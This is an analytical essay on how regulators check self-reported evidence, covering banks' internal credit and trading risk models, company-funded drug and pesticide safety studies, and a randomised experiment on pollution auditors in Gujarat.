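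This staggered introduction let Behn and colleagues compare different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two banks, and only the first has approval for the portfolio that contains its loan. Both banks estimate the chance that the toolmaker will default within a year, but only the first can hold less capital by giving a low figure. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not.

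The lower estimates were also less accurate. From 2008 to 2012, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8 per cent for loans in approved portfolios, but 2.6 per cent of them defaulted. For loans in portfolios still awaiting approval, the same banks reported an average of 2.6 per cent, and 2.2 per cent defaulted. In a 2016 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues estimated that banks underpredicted default rates in approved portfolios by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The gap appeared in every year of the study, which covered both a downturn and a recovery, so the financial crisis can't fully explain it.

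Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same company, as did banks that earned more of their income from lending. Both kinds of bank had more to gain from a low estimate. Among the 45 banks, the larger ones underreported somewhat less.

The gap between reported and actual default rates was widest for companies that the banks rated as very safe. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent defaulted. In the quarter with the highest estimates, defaults were only 1.2 times as common as reported. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have required €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 per cent. The quarter with the lowest estimates accounted for €24.4 billion of the increase.

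Sorting loans by the banks' risk estimates probably exaggerates how much the banks underestimated risk in the safest-looking group. Even an unbiased model makes errors in both directions, so the loans with the lowest estimates will include many whose risk it underestimated. But such errors should also make the highest estimates too high on average, and those were too low as well.

### Whether the banks knew

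Behn and colleagues conclude that banks "optimized" the rules, though they do not accuse anyone of outright fraud. Their best evidence is that banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer. Rates averaged 8.8 per cent in approved portfolios and 7.9 per cent in the others, which suggests that someone at the banks knew about the extra risk. The researchers had to infer these rates from companies' accounts, and could do this for only a small share of the loans. Supervisors didn't see interest rates, so they couldn't make the comparison.

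Banks' estimates for existing borrowers did not fall significantly after a portfolio gained approval, so if banks were lowering their estimates on purpose, they weren't doing it crudely. The underprediction was about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009, and 1 point larger in 2010, for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. One possible explanation is that loan officers stopped recording bad news that hadn't yet reached a company's accounts, such as doubts about its managers.

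A more innocent explanation is that banks assessed companies honestly, but the most optimistic bank was likely to offer each company the best terms and make the loan. Banks would then lend disproportionately to companies that their own models overrated, much as banks that tried many CDO designs tended to end up with one that the rating model overrated. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but it doesn't easily explain the higher interest rates. The bank has too little capital in either case, but a fine would mainly deter deliberate underreporting.

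The German supervisor delayed approval when a model performed poorly or had too little data behind it, and the approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. That supports the argument for internal models, but a model can rank borrowers well and still understate the risk of nearly all of them. Many banks had more than 100 models, and the supervisor examined them one at a time, which made a pattern across banks hard to see.

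### Different banks, the same loan

American data allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often share one large loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, examined 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013. Fifteen banks reported default probabilities to their supervisors, and Plosser and Santos compared each bank's figure with the median for the same loan.

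Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. The difference between the estimates of a low-capital and a high-capital bank could reach a percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which makes it less likely that it arose only because cautious banks both hold more capital and give higher estimates. It was also stronger for loans to private companies, which outsiders know less about, and low-capital banks' estimates were less closely related to the interest rates on the loans.

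Other studies of shared loans suggest that incentives explain only some of the disagreement. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large American banks gave very different risk estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks were systematically higher or lower than the rest. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links the differences to banks' credit models and access to private information as well as their incentives.

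The German and American results also differ on which borrowers' risk banks understated most. In Germany it was the safest companies, while in the United States the link between low capital and low risk estimates was stronger for riskier ones. Both papers explain their result by the shape of the capital formula. Behn and colleagues note that a small cut to a low estimate saves a lot of capital, and Plosser and Santos note that a high estimate needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Because the formula can explain opposite results, it is weak evidence that banks understated risk deliberately. The finding that banks short of capital report less risk is more convincing because it appears in both countries.

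### Checking trading models against daily losses

For trading risk, regulators have a much faster check. A bank reports its value-at-risk (VaR), the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Under the 1996 rules, its capital requirement is the VaR for a ten-day period times a multiplier of at least 3. Regulators set the multiplier by backtesting, which means comparing a model's past predictions with what happened. They count "exceptions", the days when the bank lost more than its one-day VaR.

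| Exceptions in the past year (about 250 trading days) | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.4–3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

The test is quite good at detecting a bad model. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year, and has about an 11 per cent chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck. If losses exceed the bank's VaR on three days in 100, the chance of leaving it rises to about 87 per cent.

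The financial penalty is weaker. A bank whose true VaR is 100 would need capital of 3 × 100 = 300 if it reported accurately. If it reports 50 and ends up in the red zone, it needs 4 × 50 = 200, a third less. By the earlier audit-and-penalty calculation, the penalty would be too small even if the regulator caught every case. The highest multiplier outweighs the saving only when a bank has understated its VaR by less than a quarter. For larger understatements, supervisors have to rely on their power to demand a better model or withdraw approval.

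Sizova (2021) also finds in *Banks' Next Top Model* that the penalties give banks only weak incentives to improve their models, and she warns that the newer Basel III rules halve the penalties. The basic multiplier also falls, from 3 to 1.5, so the largest penalty still adds a third to the capital requirement.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied 16 large banks in North America and Europe from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter, an exception being a day when losses exceed the model's estimate. The banks averaged 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, so their models overstated risk in calm markets and understated it during the crisis. Some of this was probably honest error, since the models were based on past prices and the crisis was unlike the years before it.

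But the errors also depended on capital. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, even after Begley and colleagues allowed for differences between banks and for conditions in each quarter. Banks just inside the yellow zone went on to have almost five times as many exceptions as banks just inside the green zone. Begley and colleagues argue that a model's quality is unlikely to change suddenly between four exceptions and five, but a bank already in the yellow zone has less to lose by underreporting.

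In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova used the modelling choices of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 to study how a bank could lower its VaR within the rules. Banks that used more than the required one year of past prices reported about 50 per cent more risk, and the choice of simulation method changed reported risk by about 10 per cent. Banks with little capital were about 30 per cent less likely to make the conservative choices. Outside volatile periods, the lower figures did not lead to frequent exceptions, so backtesting would usually have missed them.

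### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012, very large bets on companies' credit risk pushed JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. The bank badly wanted a lower figure, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2013 that it hurriedly adopted a new model, which cut the office's VaR by half. This ended the breach and allowed the traders to take on more risk.

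JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that staff had run the model through a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look about half as volatile. The bank went back to the old model in May. The trades eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

The mistake may well have been honest, but a bank has little reason to look for an error that has just helped it escape a limit. The Senate subcommittee also criticised the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for failing to question a model that lowered the reported risk so sharply.

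Backtesting would have been slow to catch the error. If true VaR was twice the reported figure and losses followed a bell curve, the office's losses would have exceeded the reported figure on about 12 per cent of days. Five of these exceptions would have taken around two months to accumulate, and the new model was in use for just over three months. The official test also counts losses across a bank's whole trading business, where other traders' gains can offset them. The regulator could have noticed the problem much sooner by asking JPMorgan to run both models on the same trades and explain why one showed half the risk.

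### Why loans are harder to test

A trading model makes about 250 predictions a year that a regulator can check the next day. A loan model predicts defaults over a year, and defaults tend to cluster in recessions. Suppose a bank correctly reports a 0.5 per cent default probability for thousands of similar companies. More than 1 per cent of them will still default in about 13 per cent of years, given the correlation that the Basel formula assumes. A single year with twice the predicted defaults is therefore poor evidence that the bank understated the risk.

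Behn and colleagues avoided this problem by combining five years of data from 45 banks, far more data than a supervisor has when judging one new model.

Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, identifies a further problem with penalties. Two models may agree about ordinary years and disagree only about extreme losses. The regulator then learns which model was right only after losses large enough to ruin a bank that chose the optimistic one, leaving it unable to pay a penalty.

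### Reviews, benchmarks and a floor

If penalties don't stop banks from understating risk in their loan models, supervisors can examine the models more closely. In 2017 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, began a review that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. The review found that modelling choices had contributed to capital requirements that were too low. The ECB reported in 2021 that the review had added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets, the total used to calculate how much capital they need. At a capital requirement of 8 per cent, banks would need about €22 billion more capital.

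Supervisors can also compare banks' estimates with one another, as Plosser and Santos did. This takes little work and makes an unusually low estimate easy to spot. But a bank that knows about the comparison may report what it expects other banks to report. Mariathasan and colleagues cite evidence that banks' models are already becoming more alike, so supervisors also need to compare the estimates with actual defaults.

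Behn and colleagues doubt that it would help much for supervisors to supply the risk models themselves. A bank would lose control of the formula but would still choose which loans to make, and any model that sets capital requirements gives banks a reason to look for borrowers whose risk it underestimates.

The 2017 revisions to Basel III limit how much a bank can gain from its models. An "output floor" stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of what they would be under the standard rules. For a corporate loan that would normally require 8 per cent capital, the floor is equivalent to 5.8 per cent. The bank that reported a 0.5 per cent default probability instead of 1 per cent would lose nearly all its saving. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so understating one loan's risk can still save capital if the bank's other lending keeps the total above the floor.

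The floor also weakens the reward for safe lending. If it applied to a bank that lent only to companies with a true default probability of 0.1 per cent, its capital requirement would rise from 1.5 to 5.8 per cent of the loan. Colliard's theoretical model suggests that floors could even backfire, because if safe banks have to lend less, interest rates rise, and riskier banks that the floor doesn't bind have more to gain from choosing an optimistic risk model.

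The revisions also set a minimum default probability, which is 0.05 per cent for companies. That would have made little difference to the safest-looking German loans, for which banks reported an average of 0.06 per cent.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

The European Union began applying the output floor in January 2025 at 50 per cent, and by law it rises to 55 per cent in 2026 and 72.5 per cent in 2030. Until the end of 2032, however, banks may use a lower standard weight for companies without a credit rating if the bank's own model puts their default probability at 0.5 per cent or less. The floor is meant to guard against optimistic models, but for these loans it depends on the models' own estimates. The lower weight implies a floor of about 3.8 per cent of the loan, below the 4.2 per cent that the formula gives for a reported probability of 0.5 per cent.

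The United Kingdom has moved more slowly. In January 2025 its regulator postponed its version of the rules to January 2027, with the full floor due in 2030.

The United States is close to removing internal credit models from its capital rules. In 2023, regulators proposed removing them for large banks and raising capital requirements, but keeping internal models for trading risk. They withdrew that plan in March 2026 and issued a new one, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The largest American banks currently calculate their capital twice, once by standard rules and once with internal models. Gayed (2026) reports in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* that a single set of rules would replace both calculations over five years, and that the Federal Reserve was due to vote on the final version on 10 December.

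## What comparisons of studies show about company-supplied drug and pesticide data

A bank's supervisor can eventually compare the bank's estimates with actual loan defaults. Drug and pesticide regulators have to decide before many people have used a product, and they rely mostly on studies that the manufacturer ran or paid for. Even with later experience, they correct mistakes slowly because a modest rise in a common disease is hard to trace to one chemical.

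### Who pays for the studies and who reads them

The usual justification for this arrangement is that whoever profits from a product should pay to test it. *Assessing the Reliability and Credibility of Industry Science and Scientists*, which sets out the chemical industry's case, adds that the public sector has long lacked the resources to do the testing. But paying for a study also gives a company some control over it, because the company usually picks the laboratory, and the laboratory knows what result the company wants.

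In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) information on every trial it sponsored before approval, including those that failed. The FDA's own doctors and statisticians review the trials. They commonly receive individual patients' records as well as the averages, so they can rerun the company's analysis. Nuclear regulators also use this kind of check, called confirmatory analysis.

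For pesticides in the European Union, the company submits a dossier of study reports and its own assessment of them. Officials from one member state evaluate the dossier with help from a second, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) organises a review by other experts. The European Commission then makes the decision, with the support of most member states. Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, point out that this process, as set out in European law, involves trusting companies.

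### The laboratory fraud and the rules that followed

In the 1970s, the FDA began to doubt some of the animal studies submitted to it. Inspectors found poor planning, missing records and some fraud at the laboratories, according to *35 Years of GLP in Germany*. Staff had replaced dead animals without recording it and altered data to match their final reports. Two of the worst cases involved the drug company G.D. Searle and Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), an Illinois firm that tested drugs and pesticides for many manufacturers. Congressional hearings made both cases public. Government auditors later rejected most of the IBT studies they examined, and a jury convicted three former IBT managers of fraud in 1983.

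A regulator who read only the final reports had little chance of noticing the alterations, since the altered data agreed with the reports. In 1976 the FDA therefore proposed rules for the laboratories themselves, known as Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which took effect in June 1979. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides and had found similar problems, adopted its own version. *Beyond Good Laboratory Practice* (Le Vitt, 1992) describes how closely related rules then spread to Europe and Japan.

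Under GLP, a laboratory must write down its plan, follow it, record each measurement and keep the raw data for inspectors. *Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2009) describes the original aim as better record-keeping, to make fraud less likely. Good records are useful, but a study can meet these requirements and still be badly designed.

Earlier studies had suggested that the fungicide fenamidone affected brain weight in one strain of rat, so the EPA asked its maker, Bayer, for a study of brain development in the same strain. Bayer submitted a study in a different strain. Good Laboratory Practice inspectors could have confirmed that the laboratory had dosed and weighed every rat correctly, but it took an EPA reviewer who knew the earlier results to see that the study had used the wrong strain.

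Laboratories and regulators can also interpret the results of a GLP study differently. Toxicologists look for the highest dose that causes no harmful effect, which regulators use to set exposure limits. Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's figure with a regulator's for six of the studies they examined. The regulator's figure was lower in four cases. In another, the figures matched, but the regulator had identified a more serious effect.

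The regulation of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, led to a public argument about how much weight GLP studies deserve. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* criticised the FDA and EFSA for preferring two industry-funded GLP studies to hundreds of publicly funded studies, most of which had not followed GLP. *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* defended the agencies' approach in reply, arguing that GLP lets regulators audit the raw data and that many laboratories have validated the standard test methods.

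GLP compliance is good evidence that a laboratory measured what it reports, but it gives little reason to prefer the laboratory's choice of what to measure. Academic scientists use varied methods, so they are less likely to all miss the same effect, though they also find it easier to publish a finding of harm than a finding of no harm. EFSA has since revised its position on bisphenol A, and in 2023 it cut the daily intake it considers tolerable by a factor of 20,000.

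### Company-funded trials report better results

Cochrane, an international network that pools medical research, has published the best-known reviews of whether funding affects results. In 2012, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 48 studies that compared industry-funded research with other research. Industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to have a positive outcome (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), as *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports. If half of independent trials were positive, about 66 per cent of industry-funded trials would be. The 2017 update covered 75 studies and more than 8,000 trials and reached similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

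Among more recent trials, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 per cent of those funded entirely by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 per cent of those funded partly by industry.

None of this shows that companies falsified data. They may drop weak drugs before paying for a large trial, compare a new drug with an inferior rival, leave bad results unpublished or draw conclusions that the data don't support. The 2012 review found some evidence of unsupported conclusions, but no difference between the two groups in other measures of quality, such as the risk of bias. A checklist applied to published articles can't reveal unpublished trials, so researchers needed a complete list of trials to compare with the journals.

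### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

The FDA's files contain such a list. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues used them to identify 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They then searched for the matching journal articles and asked the sponsors about trials they couldn't find. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the results:

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
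|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The journal articles covered 51 trials and presented 94 per cent of them as positive. The FDA reviewed 74 trials and judged 51 per cent of them positive. On average, the drugs' benefit looked 32 per cent larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

Unpublished trials explain only part of the difference. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* breaks the figures down by drug. Companies had published every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac), yet its benefit was still 10 per cent smaller in the FDA's data, so the articles themselves must have made the results look better. A later study of 105 trials, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, describes ten cases in which articles did this by leaving out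 unfavourable outcomes or replacing the main outcome with a secondary one.

The FDA could catch this because companies had to register in advance the trials they meant to use for approval. Its reviewers could compare the results with the original plan, whereas a journal's reviewers usually had only the manuscript. Both depended on the company for data, but for 11 trials the FDA rejected a favourable conclusion that the journals published, which is unusually direct evidence that the agency judged independently.

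The study by Turner and colleagues provides evidence about only some kinds of error. The FDA's files would not have revealed that a trial was too short to detect a side effect or that a researcher had invented patients. The study also covered only drugs that the FDA had approved, so it doesn't show how well the agency chose which drugs to approve.

The FDA's better information did not automatically reach doctors either. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, Kirsch and colleagues requested trial data on six antidepressants under freedom-of-information law. The agency's files lacked the average improvement for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit.

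### Pesticide studies that European regulators never received

Mie and Rudén used one regulator's files to check another's for developmental neurotoxicity studies, in which a laboratory gives a pesticide to pregnant and nursing rats and then examines the brains and behaviour of their young. The EU doesn't always require such a study, but a company that has one must include it in its dossier or justify leaving it out.

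Mie and Rudén identified 35 of these studies that companies had submitted to the EPA and for which an EU dossier was available. Nine, or 26 per cent, were missing from the latest dossier, and none of the nine dossiers included an explanation. Bayer had sponsored three of the missing studies and Syngenta another three.

Three of the studies affected decisions once European regulators had them. One led to lower exposure limits for the insecticide abamectin, which restricted its use on crops such as apples. Another helped get pymetrozine classified as a suspected reproductive hazard, and a third contributed to the EU's refusal to renew its approval of ethoprophos. Mie and Rudén thought four more might affect regulation. One had no effect, and they had too little information to judge the last.

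They don't know why the studies were missing. In some cases, a different company had applied for the renewal, and the original sponsor may not have passed the study on. Only the fenamiphos study showed no effect, so a wish to hide bad results doesn't easily explain why it was missing, although the applicant had asked regulators to waive the requirement for such a study when one already existed. The true share of undisclosed studies could be higher than 26 per cent, because this method can't detect a study that a company withheld from both the EPA and the EU.

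European regulators generally had no list of completed studies, so they could not tell whether a company had left out a study or nobody had done one, and they had no reason to take a company's silence as a sign of unfavorable results.

Regulators can also miss effects in studies they do have. In January 2005, a review of a rat study for the EPA concluded that the pesticide ethoprophos had affected the behaviour of young rats at every dose tested, an effect the laboratory's report had apparently not mentioned. Three months later, European regulators evaluated the same study and identified no behavioural effects. They approved ethoprophos in 2007 and adopted the EPA's conclusion only about a decade later, after Mie and Rudén had pointed it out.

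Agreement among regulators can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Mie and Rudén consider the reporting of a company-funded study of the insecticide chlorpyrifos misleading. In *Letter to the editor regarding “safety of safety evaluation of pesticides”* (Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues, 2019), the study's defenders replied that American, Australian, Canadian and European regulators had all reviewed and accepted it. If all four relied on the laboratory's account of the same rat experiment, they could all have made the same mistake.

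### The dispute over glyphosate

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup, is the world's most widely used herbicide. The EPA has consistently found it unlikely to cause cancer in people, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the EU agree. But in 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as a probable human carcinogen.

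IARC and the regulators were partly answering different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators ask whether it is likely to at the doses people encounter. IARC also considers only public evidence, whereas regulators read companies' unpublished studies. The FDA had a list of antidepressant trials and their original plans to check the companies' reports against. Pesticide regulators often had neither, so the antidepressant results do not necessarily favour their conclusions over IARC's, even though they saw more data.

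German officials drafted the health assessment for the EU's 2017 renewal of glyphosate. In 2019, the plagiarism researcher Stefan Weber and the biochemist Helmut Burtscher-Schaden reported that about half the text in its chapters on published health studies came from the companies' application without proper attribution. The copied passages included the companies' assessments of independent research. The German agency replied that officials commonly adopt an applicant's wording after checking and agreeing with it. That may be what happened, but readers can't tell which of the copied passages officials checked.

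Monsanto had also shaped the scientific literature. In 2000, the toxicologists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review that found Roundup posed no health risk to humans. A lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public in 2017. In one, an employee proposed writing another paper in-house that outside scientists "would just edit & sign", and recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review that way.

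The journal retracted the review in November 2025. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the journal's co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, objected mainly to the apparent role of unacknowledged Monsanto authors. He also criticised the review for relying on Monsanto's unpublished cancer studies when others existed. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the review's acknowledgments properly described the company's involvement. Williams's college investigated in 2017 and found no evidence that he broke its rules on ghostwriting.

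*Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) calls on the journal to reverse the retraction. The 66 signatories, some of whom work for chemical companies or consultancies, argue that the editor identified no scientific error. They say the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later reviews included those studies and reached similar conclusions. They also note that the historian Naomi Oreskes and her co-author Alexander Kaurov, who requested the retraction, had funding from a foundation linked to campaigns against industry.

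The lack of a known scientific error matters more to whether glyphosate is safe than to whether the review was independent evidence. A regulator who treated the review as a second opinion on Monsanto's data may have been getting Monsanto's own opinion. Health Canada says the retraction doesn't affect its conclusions because it evaluated the underlying studies itself, according to DTN's *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate* (2025). That is a good answer to the concern about ghostwriting, though many of those studies also came from companies.

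Government-funded reviews have not settled the question. In late 2025, the US health department asked scientists at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) to examine the evidence. This sponsor also had a view, since the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had campaigned against glyphosate for years. The scientists planned to reach formal conclusions about the strength of the evidence but later dropped that step, according to NIEHS's *Protocol Development*.

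Their reviews, published in November 2026, found an association between glyphosate-based herbicides and blood cancers in people, but could not reasonably rule out chance. Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026) quotes Cynthia Curl, a public-health professor, calling the findings "pretty impactful". The blogger Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, noted that the two human studies the reviewers rated most highly showed no link with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, the main cancer at issue. The EPA expects to finish its own updated assessment in early 2027, according to *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026).

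The EPA's judgment now matters more because the courts are less of a check on it. On 25 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that people can't sue under state law over a missing cancer warning if the EPA approved the pesticide's label without one. In *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, Hjelmaas expects this to rule out the main argument in thousands of Roundup cases. The ruling may also leave regulators less informed, since a lawsuit made Monsanto's emails public.

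### Which remedies address which problem

Registering a trial in advance makes it harder to hide the trial or change its main outcome later. Journals and American law began to require public registration in the 2000s, and the antidepressant data suggest some improvement. Companies published 14 of the 36 unfavourable trials in Turner's original study. Subtracting that study's trials from the larger set of 105 implies that companies published about 11 of the 16 unfavourable trials of newer drugs. The numbers are small, and bad publicity may have helped as much as registration.

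The EU introduced a similar rule for pesticides in March 2021. Companies must notify EFSA of a new safety study by the time it starts, so regulators can tell if the results never arrive. The rule doesn't cover older studies, which will still make up most of the evidence for many years. When Mie and Rudén wrote, the EU had 318 approved conventional active substances, and only four had been first approved in the previous five years. Companies seldom repeat old studies to renew an approval.

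Companies already have a duty to disclose older studies, but it has little effect if nobody checks for breaches or punishes them. Mie and Rudén knew of no company that had paid a penalty for withholding a pesticide study from EU regulators. By contrast, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in 2012 to withholding safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia from the FDA and accepted a fine of about $243 million.

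European regulators could check fairly easily whether companies had submitted all their studies. They could compare their files with the EPA's, as Mie and Rudén did. They could also ask for the lists of studies that GLP inspectors can obtain from laboratories, which might reveal studies that no regulator has seen. GLP doesn't require a company to submit every study, but the records it creates would show whether the company had.

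Regulators can reanalyse raw data to address a different problem, misleading accounts of studies they already have. This requires skilled staff and can't correct a poor study design or detect well-faked measurements. Publishing the data would also let outsiders look for mistakes. Roche withheld some trial data on its flu drug Tamiflu from independent researchers for years. When the researchers finally included the data, the evidence no longer supported the claim that Tamiflu reduced serious complications.

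Mie and Rudén's most ambitious proposal is for regulators to commission the studies and charge companies for them. Regulators would then choose the rat strain, know that each study existed and receive the results directly. But they would need the expertise to design good studies, and laboratories might still want to please the companies that give them other work. The benefits would come slowly, as with the 2021 rule, so comparing existing files would probably do more in the next few years.

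## Experiments that changed who chooses and pays the checker

Mie and Rudén's proposal that regulators should commission safety studies assumes that a laboratory will report differently if the company is no longer its customer. Comparing published studies can't settle this, because company-funded and independent studies differ in other ways too. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a similar idea on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers changed who chose and paid the auditor at about half of 473 industrial plants, selected by lottery, and then had independent engineers measure the pollution again.

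### How plants bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought the board's inspections were failing, ordered yearly audits from the plants most likely to pollute. For the plants in the experiment, the auditor was a private firm that the plant chose and paid. The firm visited three times a year, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and reported the readings to the board.

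As safeguards, the court had limited audit firms to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed the board to withdraw a firm's certificate for filing false reports. But audit prices suggest that these rules did not achieve much. Plants paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits because the board did nothing with them, but the court refused.

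### What the lottery changed

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most of the plants made textiles. The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. The other 233 had to accept auditors whom the researchers assigned at random and paid a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.

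In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late that year, the colleges also re-checked some of the control plants. The auditors there didn't know this could happen, and the board never saw the results, so comparing the re-checks with the original audits shows how accurate ordinary audits were.

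The auditors' reports were very inaccurate. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of control plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. If plants had been saving money by cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges would have found the same cluster just below the limit. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, presumably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a passing figure than to measure a clean chimney.

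The reform removed most false reports. The table covers all the main air and water pollutants, and its figures are approximations calculated from the published estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plant hired the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-check | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. It is hard to attribute the drop to better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system than at a plant that had hired it. When Duflo and colleagues used the re-checks to adjust for differences in actual pollution, the difference was in the same direction, but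 the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

In Gujarat, firms with the same skills and instruments reported the facts differently depending on the terms of their work. Disaster inquiries can rarely produce evidence like this. Nobody could tell from Boeing's staff survey, for example, how many findings had changed because of pressure.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depended partly on a few extremely dirty control plants, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly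 halved it, but the researchers had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters and were still over the limit afterwards. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The board issued a closure notice or cut off utilities over 70 per cent of the time when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant was at up to 1.5 times the limit. Better information reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on it. The FAA and MMS had sometimes failed to act on warnings of their own.

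The researchers tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. Plants could still avoid scrutiny by filing no audit, as around 30 per cent in both groups did in a given year, and the dirtiest control plants may have been especially likely to do so.

### Which parts made the difference

Every plant in the reformed group got a randomly chosen auditor, central payment and re-checks together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. The reform also changed who paid the auditors and greatly increased their pay at the same time. Some auditors may have invented readings partly because the old fee didn't cover the cost of taking them.

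The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began in 2010, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. This looks like an effect of the bonus, but anything else that changed at those plants at the same time could have caused it. When the colleges re-checked an auditor's work at a control plant, the auditor's later reports on control plants seemed to become more accurate, perhaps because it had learned that re-checks were possible there too.

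The bonus alone was probably too small to make honest auditing more profitable than fabrication. The researchers estimated that travelling to a plant and taking the samples cost about $520 more per audit than making up the numbers, while the least accurate auditors earned only $350 less than the most accurate. Auditors in the reformed group also reported more pollution from the start, a year before the bonus was introduced. They probably feared losing their certificates or their place in a scheme that many auditors wanted to join. Re-checking a fifth of readings was enough to make that threat credible because the colleges were judging the auditor as well as the audit, and an auditor that made ten visits had about an 89 per cent chance of at least one re-check.

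Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen if nobody re-checked the audits, and an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency if assignment were not random. In their view, a higher fee without monitoring would just have been extra income for the auditors.

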